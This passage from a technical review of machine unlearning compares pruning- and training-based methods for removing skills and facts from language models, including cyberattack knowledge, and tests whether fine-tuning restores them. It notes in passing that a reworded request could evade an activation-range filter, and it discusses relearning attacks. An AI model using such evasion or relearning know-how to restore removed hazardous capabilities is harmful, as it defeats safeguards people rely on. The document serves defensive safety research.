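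Key Space Detection caused the most forgetting in the maths and code tests and had a negligible effect on the retained skill and MMLU. It can also block several skills at once, using a separate box for each. The table shows Llama-3-70B's percentage accuracy before and after blocking both maths and code. MBPP+ checks the programs with 35 times as many test cases as MBPP.

| | GSM8K | MBPP | MBPP+ | MMLU |
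|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 47.5 | 61.1 | 51.1 | 64.9 |
| After | 8.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 64.8 |

These results are excellent for a filter, but they aren't evidence of forgetting, because the method, like Neuron Adjust, leaves all the model's knowledge of maths and Python in its weights. Selective pruning destroys weights, so comparing it with these two methods is uneven. The tests also don't show how hard the check would be to evade. The forget and test questions came from the same datasets, and extra test cases for a program make no difference if the model refuses to write the program. A reworded request would evade the check if it pushed just one of the 14,336 activations outside its range.

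### Does sharing cause the damage?

Intuitively, unlearning does more harm when the unwanted knowledge shares neurons with everything else, but this is hard to prove by comparing different skills or unlearning methods. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) instead varied the model and kept the data and unlearning methods the same. They trained six 254-million-parameter models on English Wikipedia, with biology as the forget set and unrelated subjects as the retain set.

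A training procedure controlled how much biology shared, or was entangled, with the other subjects inside the model. In each layer, it reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward neurons for biology. Biology articles updated only these reserved parts. A random tenth of the other articles passed through the model with the reserved parts switched off, and the rest trained the whole model. The six models used this procedure for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of their training, and ordinary training before that. By three measures, biology became more separate from the other subjects in the models' final layer as the procedure took up more of the training, with the biggest change between 40% and 60%.

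Wybitul and colleagues then applied three unlearning methods to every model. The first raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set. The second trains on the retain set while pushing the weights away from their original values. The third, RMU, steers the model's internal representations of forget text in random directions. They compared the damage once the loss on biology had risen by 0.4, which corresponds to about 1.5 times the original perplexity. Under the first and third methods, the retain loss rose about four times as much in the ordinary model as in the most separated models. Under the second, it rose about 1.3 times as much, but the error ranges overlapped.

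This is good evidence that entanglement causes some of the damage, though the training procedure may also have changed other properties of the models. None of the three methods deletes neurons, and the effect could be larger with pruning, which removes a shared neuron entirely. These models would be well suited to testing that, because the reserved feed-forward neurons make up only 1.6% of each layer, less than a single round of selective pruning usually removes.

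### Treating shared neurons separately

One way to limit the damage in an existing model is to handle shared neurons differently from specialised ones. *CLUE* does this by comparing the circuits behind the two datasets, meaning the connected components that the model needs for each. It describes each circuit as a network of AND and OR gates, then looks for an assignment of 1 (keep) or 0 (forget) to every component that satisfies

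Φ_f ∧ Φ_r ∧ ¬output_f ∧ output_r

Φ_f and Φ_r are the logical descriptions of the two circuits, and ∧ means "and". The last two terms require the forget circuit to fail and the retain circuit to work. Suppose the forget circuit works if neuron A or neuron B is present, while the retain circuit needs both B and neuron C. Breaking the forget circuit requires removing both A and B, but preserving the retain circuit requires keeping B and C. A is therefore a forget neuron, C is a retain neuron, and B is a conflict neuron because it would have to be both removed and kept.

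Conflict neurons were more common than forget neurons. With questions about cyberattacks as the forget set and a pronoun-resolution task as the retain set, 32% of the neurons in Zephyr-7B-beta were in conflict and 16% were specific to the forget set. With sentiment classification as the retain set, the shares were 44% and 4%. These "neurons" are larger components, such as whole feed-forward layers, so they are more likely to overlap than the individual feed-forward neurons that selective pruning deletes. Even so, if most of the components used for the forget set are shared, deleting only the specialised ones may leave much of the skill intact.

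*CLUE* trains the forget neurons for one round and then the conflict neurons for five. The next table compares its accuracy in the sentiment classification experiment with that of WAGLE, a method from Jia and colleagues that scores individual weights.

| | Cyberattack questions (%) | Sentiment (%) | Unrelated tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 55.5 | 72.7 | 62.4 |
| WAGLE | 29.2 | 77.1 | 38.4 |
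| *CLUE* | 26.7 | 91.0 | 38.8 |

When the second stage trained all the weights instead of just the conflict neurons, sentiment accuracy fell by 26.4 points, so treating those neurons separately helped preserve performance on the retain task. But the model still lost more than a third of its accuracy on unrelated tasks, almost as much as with WAGLE. The high sentiment score measures how well the model learned the task it was trained on and is little evidence of how the edit affected its other abilities, because a narrow retain set protects only a narrow range of skills.

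### Repair training after pruning

Another option is to delete the neurons first and then train them to recover their useful functions. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) did this with models that take images and text in *Cross-Modal Unlearning via Influential Neuron Path Editing in Multimodal Large Language Models*. Their method, MIP-Editor, selects paths of neurons through the network instead of scoring each neuron separately. It starts in the first layer and adds, from each successive layer, the neuron that gives the path the highest combined attribution score. The score uses integrated gradients for text and squared gradients for images.

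MIP-Editor then sets the chosen neurons' activations to zero and trains only those neurons. The training pushes the model's representations of the forget set in random directions, much as RMU does, and keeps those of the retain set close to what they were. Selective pruning would need a change to allow this kind of repair, because its deleted neurons receive no gradient.

The main tests used personal profiles, with 5% of them as the forget set. The table shows accuracy in percent for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and for versions of the method with one part changed.

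| Version | Forget, images | Retain, images | Forget, text | Retain, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39.2 | 37.7 | 49.6 | 47.2 |
| Pruning without repair | 43.6 | 46.0 | 42.8 | 52.1 |
| Neurons chosen by activation | 2.4 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Training the full model, no pruning | 8.0 | 14.7 | 12.0 | 11.0 |
| Full MIP-Editor | 4.8 | 58.2 | 9.3 | 36.3 |

Pruning without repair caused almost no forgetting, so most of the forgetting in the full method must come from the training. Choosing neurons by their activation instead of by path destroyed performance on both the forget and retain sets, which is another reason not to rely on activity alone. The full method did much better, but it still changed what the model could do on the retained profiles. Accuracy on image questions about them rose well above its original level, which suggests that the model learned more about them during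 the training, while accuracy on text questions about them fell by 11 points. The method was also much less effective on LLaVA-1.5-7B, where accuracy on image questions about the forgotten profiles fell only from 56.8% to 38.4%.

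## Whether removed knowledge returns after fine-tuning

Pochinkov and Schoots suspected that selective pruning removes a behaviour rather than hiding it, but they did not test this. They suggested doing so with the anamnesis index, which is based on how much fine-tuning a model needs to regain its original performance on the forget set. That amount means little by itself, because a model that never had the skill would also acquire it from enough examples. The most useful comparison is with a model that was never trained on the forget set. If the pruned model learns the material much faster, it has probably kept some of the knowledge.

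Other researchers have since run tests of this kind. Ordinary fine-tuning can't revive the deleted neurons, but the rest of the network can recover some of their function. How much returns depends on the model, how much the pruning removed and the text in the fine-tuning data.

### Why a deleted neuron stays deleted

Fine-tuning changes each weight according to the gradient of the loss L with respect to that weight. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the feed-forward layer's output, and let u_i = w_in,i · z + b_in,i be the number that goes into neuron i's activation function. For each token, the chain rule gives

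∂L/∂w_out,i = a_i g

∂L/∂w_in,i = (g · w_out,i) σ′(u_i) z

∂L/∂b_in,i = (g · w_out,i) σ′(u_i)

Selective pruning sets a neuron's input weights, bias and output weights to zero. This makes u_i zero, so a_i is zero and the output weights get no gradient. The gradients for the input weights and bias are multiplied by w_out,i, so they are zero too. The first training step therefore leaves all of these parameters at zero, and so does every later step, whatever the training text.

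The argument fails if only one side of the neuron is zero.

| Weights at zero | ReLU neuron | GELU or Swish neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Output only | Can revive | Can revive |
| Input and bias only | Stays off | Can revive |
| Output, input and bias | Stays off | Stays off |

If only a neuron's output weights are set to zero, its activation a_i is still nonzero on the same text as before, so the output weights get a gradient and start to grow back. Dai and colleagues' method of erasing relations has this weakness because it zeroes only output weights. If only the input weights and bias are set to zero, the output weights get no gradient, but the input weights can still get one. Its size depends on the slope σ′(0), which is 0.5 for GELU and Swish. ReLU's slope is undefined at zero, but standard software treats it as zero, so a ReLU neuron stays off.

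A gated neuron's contribution is the product of three parts, which depend on its gate, input and output weights. The gradient for each part contains the other two, so zeroing any two of the three sets of weights freezes the neuron, but zeroing only one doesn't. Freezing an attention neuron requires zeroing both its row of W_v and the matching column of W_o. If several heads share the value matrix, the matching column must be zeroed for every head, because any remaining column would pass a gradient back to the deleted row.

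Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, found that unlearning by training works best when it changes the weights that feed the activation function (the first matrix of an ordinary feed-forward layer, or the gate matrix of a gated one). They use similar reasoning to explain this, suggesting that only these weights can switch a neuron off, and that an inactive neuron's incoming and outgoing weights then get no updates. A switched-off neuron is less secure than a deleted one because changes in earlier layers could alter its input and switch it back on.

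The derivation assumes that each weight changes only according to its own gradient, which isn't always true of fine-tuning methods that change many weights together through shared parameters. More importantly, the derivation covers only the deleted neurons. A round that prunes 2% of the feed-forward neurons leaves the other 98% and all of the attention neurons free to change, and many of these are active on the forget set. A model can compensate for some deletions through self-repair without any training, and fine-tuning gives it another way to compensate.

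### How other neurons take over

Lo and colleagues studied this process by retraining their small name-recognition models after deleting the top half of the neurons for location. The table shows F1 scores for names of all kinds, averaged over three runs. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Stage | DistilBERT, top half deleted | DistilGPT2, top half deleted | DistilGPT2, random half deleted |
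|---|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 0.937 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| After pruning | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.219 |
| After 2 epochs | 0.915 | 0.454 | 0.330 |
| After 8 epochs | 0.928 | 0.507 | 0.453 |

In DistilBERT, two epochs of fine-tuning restored about 98% of the lost score. The result was similar when Lo and colleagues deleted the neurons for people's names instead. F1 fell from 0.938 to 0.037, then rose to 0.905 after two epochs.

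The concept also moved to different layers after retraining. Before pruning, DistilBERT's last layer had the largest share of the neurons that ranked highly for location, at 22%. After retraining, it had 9%, and layer 4, two layers earlier, had the largest share, at 20%. In GPT-2, a larger model, the high-ranking neurons were spread fairly evenly across the layers after retraining. Because the ranking is relative, these shares show where the concept was strongest but don't measure its strength.

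The neurons that took over had often already responded to related words. One neuron in layer 5 of DistilBERT originally responded most to tokens such as "1970", "Bronze" and "Egyptian". After eight epochs, its top tokens still included "Bronze" and "Egyptian", but also "Maltese" and "Malaysian". Lo and colleagues suggest that such neurons were primed to relearn the concept, though they warn that the relationship is uncertain. If they are right, a second round of pruning would do more damage to other concepts, because the relearned concept would now share neurons with them.

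This is strong evidence that a network can reorganise itself after heavy damage, but weak evidence about selective pruning. Lo and colleagues deleted half of all the neurons, far more than anyone would delete to remove a skill from a model they still wanted to use. They also retrained the model on the task's own data for two epochs. The original fine-tuning had lasted only three, so this came close to teaching the task again from the beginning. They didn't compare the result with an equally damaged model that had never learned the task. The neurons they deleted also appear to be coordinates of each layer's output rather than units inside the feed-forward layers, so the derivation above doesn't apply to them directly.

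In DistilGPT2, deleting a random half of the neurons did more damage than deleting the top-ranked half. Both pruned models recovered fully, though the randomly pruned one took longer. Recovery therefore doesn't require the surviving neurons to be related to the deleted ones.

### Selective pruning after fine-tuning

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, tested selective pruning itself. They used the TOFU questions about invented authors, with 1%, 5% or 10% of the data as the forget set, and two Llama 3.2 models with about 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. They measured forgetting by extraction strength:

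ES = 1 − k/n

Here n is the number of tokens in the answer, and k is the smallest number of opening tokens after which the model completes the rest correctly. For a 20-token answer, extraction strength is 0.75 if k is 5 and 0.05 if k is 19. A model never trained on the forget set scored 0.064 on average because some answers are partly predictable, so complete forgetting would give a score near 0.064 rather than zero.

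After unlearning, each model was fine-tuned for one epoch on the retain set, the forget set or both. The table averages results over the three forget-set sizes. General ability is TOFU's combined score on material other than the forget set, measured before fine-tuning.

| Model and method | ES after unlearning | Rise, retain data | Rise, forget data | Rise, both | Average rise | General ability |
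|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, never saw forget set | 0.064 | −0.001 | 0.017 | 0.007 | 0.008 | 0.596 |
| 1B, selective pruning | 0.124 | 0.047 | 0.076 | 0.113 | 0.079 | 0.486 |
| 1B, NPO | 0.126 | 0.089 | 0.071 | 0.205 | 0.122 | 0.487 |
| 1B, RMU | 0.105 | 0.307 | 0.315 | 0.637 | 0.420 | 0.561 |
| 3B, never saw forget set | 0.064 | 0.007 | 0.022 | 0.019 | 0.016 | 0.658 |
| 3B, selective pruning | 0.187 | 0.112 | 0.244 | 0.257 | 0.204 | 0.589 |
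| 3B, NPO | 0.082 | 0.026 | 0.093 | 0.198 | 0.106 | 0.663 |
| 3B, RMU | 0.054 | 0.068 | 0.085 | 0.700 | 0.284 | 0.664 |

The 1B comparison with negative preference optimization (NPO) is unusually well matched, because the two methods left almost the same extraction strength and general ability. Less knowledge returned when the pruned model was fine-tuned, with an average rise of 0.079 compared with 0.122 for NPO. The pruned model's rise was still about ten times that of the model that had never seen the forget set, so pruning had left some knowledge recoverable.

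The advantage disappeared in the larger model. Selective pruning removed less knowledge there than NPO did and reduced general ability more, and almost twice as much knowledge returned after fine-tuning. Extraction strength still rose less during fine-tuning with selective pruning than with RMU. But pruning had removed less to begin with, so average extraction strength after fine-tuning was higher than with RMU (0.391 against 0.339).

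Chen and colleagues don't explain the difference between the two sizes. They pruned the same 5% share in both, but this removed less of the knowledge at 3B, which may have left more for fine-tuning to build on. Their settings also include a cosine threshold that Pochinkov and Schoots don't describe, so the two versions of the method may differ in some details. The pattern doesn't fit the earlier finding that skills are easier to separate in larger models, but two models from one family are too few to establish a trend.

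### Which deletions survive

Chen and colleagues argue that an edit's resistance to fine-tuning depends on which weights it changes. In any linear layer y = Wx, the weight W_ij connects input j to output i, and its gradient is

∂L/∂W_ij = (∂L/∂y_i) · x_j

If input x_j is zero on all of the fine-tuning text, its weight can't change. A deleted weight whose input is active only on the forget set should therefore stay deleted during fine-tuning on retain data. Chen and colleagues note that this argument holds only approximately, for small changes, and that it weakens when the fine-tuning data includes forget data, which activates those inputs again.

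Knowledge can also return while the deleted weights stay deleted. Neurons that selective pruning fully deletes get no gradient from any text, which is stronger protection than Chen and colleagues' argument offers for single weights. Yet extraction strength rose after selective pruning in every condition in the table, including fine-tuning on retain data alone. The knowledge must have returned through intact parts of the model.

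To identify the best weights to delete, Chen and colleagues give each one two scores:

F_ij = |W_ij| · x_j(forget) / (x_j(retain) + ε)

R_ij = |W_ij| · x_j(retain) / (x_j(forget) + ε)

x_j(forget) and x_j(retain) measure how active input j is on each dataset. F is high for large weights whose inputs are more active on the forget set, and R is high for those whose inputs are more active on the retain set. In a feed-forward layer's W_out, the inputs are the neurons' activations, so F is a neuron's forget-retain score multiplied by the size of one of its output weights. In matrices that read from the residual stream, the inputs are coordinates of that stream.

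They use the same scores to predict whether an edit will last, without doing any fine-tuning. Let D be the list of squared changes that an unlearning method made to the weights. The Forget-Retain Alignment Gap is

FRAG = cos(F, D) − cos(R, D)

The cosine is 1 when two lists are in exact proportion and 0 when large values in one never coincide with large values in the other. In an invented example, four weights each have size 1, and their inputs are 5, 1, 1 and 0.2 times as active on the forget set as on the retain set. This gives F = (5, 1, 1, 0.2) and R = (0.2, 1, 1, 5).

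| Edit | Distance moved | cos(F, D) | cos(R, D) | FRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the first weight | 1 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.92 |
| Delete all four | 2 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Delete the last weight | 1 | 0.04 | 0.96 | −0.92 |

Earlier researchers proposed predicting robustness from the overall distance that unlearning moves the weights. By that measure, the best of these edits is deleting everything, whereas under FRAG it is the edit confined to the forget set.

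Across 30 unlearned models that still worked, FRAG had a rank correlation of −0.78 with the rise in extraction strength after fine-tuning on both datasets, compared with −0.36 for distance. A correlation of −1 would be perfect prediction. Without the models that Chen and colleagues made with their own pruning method, the correlations were −0.74 for FRAG and −0.10 for distance, so the result doesn't depend on that method. On the 1B model, they also tested replacing the activity-based importance in the formula with several alternatives that need gradients, and all of them predicted worse.

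FRAG mainly separates pruning, which changes a small set of weights, from training, which changes nearly all of them. It ranks the training methods poorly and can rank pruning too highly. In the 3B model, selective pruning scored 0.941 and NPO 0.002 (both in hundredths), but almost twice as much knowledge returned after selective pruning as after NPO.

### Forget-Retain Pruning

Chen and colleagues turned their two scores into a pruning method, Forget-Retain Pruning. It ranks the weights in each row of a matrix and deletes those with the highest values of

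S_ij = rank(F_ij) − β · rank(R_ij) + λ · rank(|W_ij|)

Larger values get higher ranks. The constant β sets how strongly the method avoids weights that matter to the retain set, and λ makes it favour large weights so that each deletion has a noticeable effect. Ranks work better than raw scores, which a few very large weights can dominate. When Chen and colleagues deleted the same 3% share of feed-forward weights but chose them by multiplying weight size by the forget-retain ratio, general ability fell to zero.

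The comparison of the new method with selective pruning used the 1B model, with 10% of TOFU as the forget set. The rise occurred after fine-tuning on the forget and retain sets together.

| Method and share deleted | ES after unlearning | Rise | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective pruning, 2.5% | 0.274 | 0.173 | 0.539 |
| Forget-Retain Pruning, 2.5% | 0.068 | 0.067 | 0.434 |
| Selective pruning, 5% | 0.131 | 0.144 | 0.499 |
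| Forget-Retain Pruning, 5% | 0.050 | 0.043 | 0.315 |
| Forget-Retain Pruning, 1.5% | 0.090 | 0.079 | 0.483 |

When both methods pruned the same share, Forget-Retain Pruning forgot more and let less return, but it damaged general ability much more. It is fairer to compare selective pruning at 5% with Forget-Retain Pruning at 1.5%, which left general ability at similar levels (0.499 and 0.483). Forget-Retain Pruning, which deletes single weights, still did better, with little more than half the rise after fine-tuning. This supports the view that whole neurons are too coarse a unit, at least for facts about particular people.

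Longer fine-tuning brought most of the knowledge back. The next table shows extraction strength in the same setting after different numbers of epochs. Chen and colleagues left selective pruning out of this test.

| Method | Before | 1 epoch | 3 epochs | 5 epochs | 10 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never saw forget set | 0.060 | 0.068 | 0.097 | 0.126 | 0.365 |
| Forget-Retain Pruning | 0.062 | 0.120 | 0.203 | 0.318 | 0.752 |
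| NPO | 0.085 | 0.137 | 0.255 | 0.404 | 0.820 |
| RMU | 0.035 | 0.461 | 0.792 | 0.936 | 0.999 |

Because the fine-tuning data contained the answers, even the model that had never seen them before reached an extraction strength of 0.365. The model edited with Forget-Retain Pruning reached 0.752 after ten epochs, about twice as high, although the two had started at almost the same level. That difference is better evidence of surviving knowledge than the total rise, so a low score immediately after pruning evidently doesn't mean that the knowledge is gone.

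### Cyber knowledge in a larger model

The most favourable result for selective pruning comes from the WMDP questions on cyberattacks. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct only on retain data. They also tested a copy with random noise added to its feed-forward weights. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Method | Cyber, after the edit | Cyber, after fine-tuning | MMLU, after the edit |
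|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 58.3 | 58.1 | 78.8 |
| Selective pruning | 51.5 | 51.3 | 76.4 |
| Forget-Retain Pruning | 42.9 | 41.7 | 66.8 |
| RMU | 47.9 | 55.2 | 78.2 |
| Random noise | 56.2 | 53.5 | 74.0 |

None of the knowledge that selective pruning removed came back after fine-tuning, whereas the RMU model regained about 70% of what it had lost. But selective pruning hadn't removed much. The pruned model lost only about a fifth of its accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing. Stability alone is a poor test of unlearning. Accuracy in the model with added random noise didn't rise after fine-tuning either, probably because that model had lost almost nothing that fine-tuning could restore.

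Forget-Retain Pruning removed nearly half of the accuracy above chance on the cyber questions, but also more than a fifth of it on MMLU. Selective pruning removed less than a twentieth on MMLU, so it was more selective here, but the model still answered half of the cyber questions, too many to be considered safe. Selective pruning showed a similar pattern on Zephyr-7B-beta, where accuracy fell from 44.6% to 41.4% after pruning and was 40.7% after fine-tuning. Neither test included fine-tuning on text about cyberattacks, which the TOFU results suggest would be more likely to restore the removed knowledge.

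The gap between the two pruning methods was also small on MUSE-News, a benchmark for forgetting news articles. In Llama-2-7B, extraction strength rose by 0.072 after selective pruning, 0.067 after Forget-Retain Pruning and 0.205 after RMU. Selective pruning preserved more of the retained material than Forget-Retain Pruning did (0.432 against 0.379). The case for deleting single weights is therefore stronger on TOFU than elsewhere.

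### Neurons, weights and selective updates

*Unlearning Needs to be More Selective* found that neuron pruning did not stop fine-tuning from restoring the removed knowledge. Almost every method tested lowered the model's accuracy on the forget set, but fine-tuning usually restored it almost immediately.

Sondej and colleagues tested neuron pruning on Pythia-14M, with Python functions as the forget set and Wikipedia text as the retain set. They removed comments from the code so that the model wouldn't unlearn English. Deleting single weights worked better than pruning neurons, as it did in the TOFU comparison. They scored each weight by multiplying the activation before it by the activation after it.

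The failure may be weaker evidence about larger models. Pythia-14M has about a ninth as many parameters as the smallest models that Pochinkov and Schoots pruned, and they found skills hardest to separate in the Pythia family. Sondej and colleagues also normally rejected any attempt that raised the loss on the retain set by more than 0.05, or about 5% in perplexity. Neuron pruning may not remove much from such a small model within that limit.

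MUDMAN unlearns by training, but it changes a weight only if the gradient for unlearning has the same sign as the gradient for improving on the retain set. For example, if the two gradients are 0.3 and 0.1, the weight changes because the same step serves both aims, but if they are 0.3 and −0.1, it stays the same. This rule accounted for most of MUDMAN's 40% improvement over TAR, an earlier method designed to resist fine-tuning.

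MUDMAN also trains a copy of the model to relearn the forget set, then uses the copy's gradients to unlearn in the original. Sondej and colleagues hypothesize that ordinary unlearning soon makes the relevant circuits dormant, after which gradients can no longer be used to locate them and the erasing stops. If so, the lack of gradient that keeps a deleted neuron off would also prevent unlearning from changing a dormant neuron's weights, and the knowledge in them could return if a change elsewhere reactivated the neuron. Deletion avoids this problem because it destroys the weights immediately.

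### Neurons that hide knowledge

Training can also hide knowledge by creating opposition to it. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked for this by measuring each neuron's influence on the answer that the model should forget:

A = h · ∂P/∂h

Here h is the neuron's activation and P is the probability of the answer. A is positive if the neuron raises that probability and negative if it lowers it. For each neuron, Yang and colleagues took the highest and lowest values of A across the tokens of a prompt and compared them before and after unlearning.

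Suppose, as a simplification, that neurons supporting an answer contribute +6 in total and neurons opposing it contribute −1. Unlearning could reduce the support to +1, which would erase most of the knowledge, or increase the opposition to −6, which would only hide it. Either change brings the total to zero, so the model's answers might look the same. But if fine-tuning then weakens the opposition, the hidden knowledge returns.

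Yang and colleagues found that common training-based methods mostly increased opposition to the answers, through what they call "spurious unlearning neurons". In Llama-3.2-3B, these neurons were mainly in the query and key parts of attention, which determine the tokens a head attends to. Gradient difference, which raises the loss on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set, reduced support for the answers only in the last layers.

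Yang and colleagues then tested whether the knowledge returned, using multiple-choice questions about famous people. They kept only the forget-set questions that the unlearned model answered wrongly, so accuracy started at zero. The table shows the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B after two kinds of fine-tuning. The model fine-tuned on a tenth of the forget set was tested on the remaining questions, and the model fine-tuned on unrelated instructions was tested on all the questions they had kept. SSIUU is their method, which penalizes increasing the opposition.

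| Unlearning method | After a tenth of the forget set (%) | After unrelated instructions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 68.4 | 16.7 |
| Gradient difference | 48.1 | 33.3 |
| RMU | 52.6 | 14.3 |
| NPO | 18.3 | 18.6 |
| SSIUU | 14.8 | 13.3 |

Each question has three options, so a model that had forgotten the answers would get about a third right by guessing. Yang and colleagues treat any increase in accuracy as recovery, but only the three highest figures in the first column are clear evidence that knowledge returned. In this model, none of the results for fine-tuning on unrelated instructions is above chance. In Qwen2.5-3B, however, fine-tuning on unrelated instructions after gradient ascent raised accuracy to 63.6%, so harmless fine-tuning can sometimes bring knowledge back.

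The TOFU questions avoid this problem because the model has to write the answers. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned models on a tenth of that forget set and measured how much their answers to the rest overlapped with the correct ones. Overlap rose from 14.0% to 88.0% for the model unlearned with RMU, from 19.3% to 45.4% with gradient difference, and from 17.8% to 31.8% with SSIUU. The original model's overlap was 90.4%, so RMU had erased very little.

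Hidden knowledge can be detected even before fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues read out predictions from the model's intermediate layers and checked whether they favoured the correct answer over a random wrong one. With no information about the correct answer, the predictions should favour it half of the time. After gradient difference, some layers favoured it only about 20% of the time, so they still contained information about it. After SSIUU, the rate was close to 50%.

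These results give some support to Pochinkov and Schoots's hypothesis, because pruning only removes contributions and has no training step that could create new opposition to the answer. But some of the contributions it removes may oppose the answer, and it leaves many supporting neurons in place if they are also active on the retain set. Measuring the support that remains in a pruned model would show how much knowledge fine-tuning could build on.

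### The role of wording

Fine-tuning can restore forgotten answers even when the new text doesn't contain them. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found that similar wording matters more than a shared topic, which many researchers had assumed mattered most. They reran an earlier benchmark that had ranked text by its relevance to the forgotten topic, but gave every kind of text the same number of training steps and recorded the highest level of recovery. Most of the advantage of relevant text disappeared. On questions about Harry Potter, meaningless Latin filler restored about as much as descriptions of the characters.

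Their main experiment used a version of Llama-2-7B that had learned the TOFU authors. They made it forget ten of these authors, then tested whether it could still give their full names. They fine-tuned it either on other questions about the same ten authors, such as their birthplace, or on questions asking for the full names of different authors. Fine-tuning on the questions about different authors brought back more of the forgotten names after all three unlearning methods they tried. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, for instance, it restored names within a few updates, while fine-tuning on questions about the same authors restored none.

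As a control, Yoon and colleagues ran the same fine-tuning on a model that had never seen the ten authors, and it never produced any of the names. The unlearned model therefore didn't learn the names from the fine-tuning text, so they must have survived the unlearning.

The names seem to have returned because unlearning had mainly suppressed the form of the answer. Most of the answers begin with a stock phrase such as "The full name of the author is", followed by the name. Yoon and colleagues divided the loss on the stock phrase by the loss on the name, and the ratio rose throughout unlearning. Fine-tuning on similar sentences restored the phrase, and the model then gave the name too. When they rewrote the forget-set questions in many ways before unlearning, the ratio settled near 1, and after 50 steps of unlearning, fine-tuning didn't bring the names back. The model also needed fewer steps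 to forget, and its average score on the retain set was 0.31 instead of 0.16.

Yoon and colleagues didn't test pruning, but activity scores have a similar weakness, because a neuron can get a high score by responding to the format of the forget set. TOFU partly protects against this because its retain set contains questions about other invented authors in the same style. Neurons that respond only to the style should be about equally active on both sets and score close to 1. The similarity between the sets also makes fine-tuning on the retain set a demanding test, and may explain why some knowledge returned in Chen and colleagues' pruned models even when the fine-tuning data contained nothing about the forgotten authors.

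The coding experiments had less protection against relearning. If pruning removed neurons that respond to the layout of code, other neurons could probably relearn that layout from any text with a similar one. Writing the same programming knowledge as code, pseudocode and ordinary prose would make the forget set less dependent on any one format. The scores might then favour neurons that respond to the content, but the prose would also make the forget set more like the retain set, and so harder to separate from it.

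## Whether the scores find where knowledge is stored

Selective pruning assumes that the neurons with the highest forget-retain scores hold the unwanted knowledge. A drop in performance after pruning doesn't establish this, because a model can lose an answer without losing the knowledge behind it. Suppose early neurons look up facts about Ireland and add them to the residual stream, and later neurons pick out the capital. Deleting either group would stop the model from answering "Dublin", but only deleting the first would remove the fact.

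*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) draws this distinction for facts such as which sport an athlete plays. Methods that trace effects on the output can favour the components that extract a fact over those that look it up. The paper hypothesizes that edits to the lookup stage are more robust, because editing extraction leaves the knowledge in the residual stream, where an attacker may find another way to extract it.

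The size of the drop in performance after deleting neurons also doesn't reliably show where knowledge is stored. Deleting the neuron that carries a super weight can ruin almost everything a model does, but that neuron can't hold all of the model's knowledge. Conversely, if either of two groups of neurons is enough to recall a fact, the model can still recall it after one group is deleted, even though both groups hold the fact.

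Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) point out in *LACUNA* that checking one score against another is circular, because it measures only whether the two methods agree. Two scores that both favour neurons responding to brackets would agree about which neurons hold coding ability, and both could be wrong. Niu and colleagues' critique of knowledge neurons shows that a score can pass its own tests and still pick out patterns of wording rather than knowledge.

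Agreement is more convincing when it comes from different kinds of evidence. In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts in the weights by working out which words a parameter vector promotes. They collected hundreds of vectors that each encode a recognisable concept in two open models. Existing unlearning methods hardly changed these vectors, whereas directly deleting them removed the associated knowledge and made the models less vulnerable to adversarial prompts. This is good evidence that some knowledge is stored in specific places, but it covers only concepts that researchers can read from a vector. A stronger test is to put knowledge in a chosen place and see whether a score finds it.

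### Planting sentences in chosen neurons

In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) ran such a test with 156 sentences about things that became prominent in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. The models were trained on older data, so they couldn't have memorized the sentences already. For each sentence, the researchers took a fresh copy of a model, chose 1% or 0.1% of its feed-forward neurons at random, and fine-tuned only those neurons' output vectors until the model had memorized the sentence.

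They tested five ways of finding the chosen neurons.

| Method | How it scores a neuron |
|---|---|
| Activations | Size of its activation on the sentence, multiplied by the length of its output vector |
| Integrated gradients | The attribution score that Dai and colleagues used |
| Zero-out | Effect of deleting that neuron alone |
| Slimming | A learned mask that switches off as many neurons as possible while preserving the sentence |
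| Hard Concrete | The same idea, with a different way of pushing the mask towards zero |

All five methods did much better than chance. The two mask-based methods did best and Activations did worst overall. When Chang and colleagues planted a sentence in 0.1% of the neurons and let each method select 0.5%, Hard Concrete found more than 80% of those neurons in three of four models, compared with 0.5% for random guessing. But because the method selected five times as many neurons as held the sentence, deleting its whole selection would remove at least four unrelated neurons for each correct one.

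Activations resembles selective pruning's importance measure, but it uses only the text to be forgotten, so its result is weak evidence about the forget-retain score. The test would also be unfair to that score. A neuron's activation depends on its input weights, which Chang and colleagues froze, so planting a sentence could change activations only indirectly, through changes in earlier layers. Planting directly changes the neuron's output vector, but the length of that vector cancels out of a plain forget-retain ratio. A neuron could therefore begin to store the sentence while its ratio stayed almost the same. In ordinary training, the input weights change too, so a neuron can become more active on the text it helps to store.

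### Deleting memorized passages

Chang and colleagues also tested the methods on passages that models had memorized during their original training, such as poems, web addresses and software code. Nobody knows where a model stores these, so the researchers deleted the neurons that each method selected and measured how much accuracy the models lost. The table shows the loss, in percentage points, on the target passage and on other memorized passages after 0.5% of the neurons in each layer were deleted.

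| Method | GPT2-XL, target | GPT2-XL, others | Pythia-6.9B, target | Pythia-6.9B, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 57.1 | 4.8 | 57.7 | 14.7 |
| Slimming | 57.8 | 6.4 | 48.7 | 11.3 |
| Zero-out | 46.1 | 4.8 | – | – |
| Integrated gradients | 40.8 | 3.4 | 32.3 | 4.9 |
| Activations | 29.5 | 4.7 | 26.8 | 8.1 |
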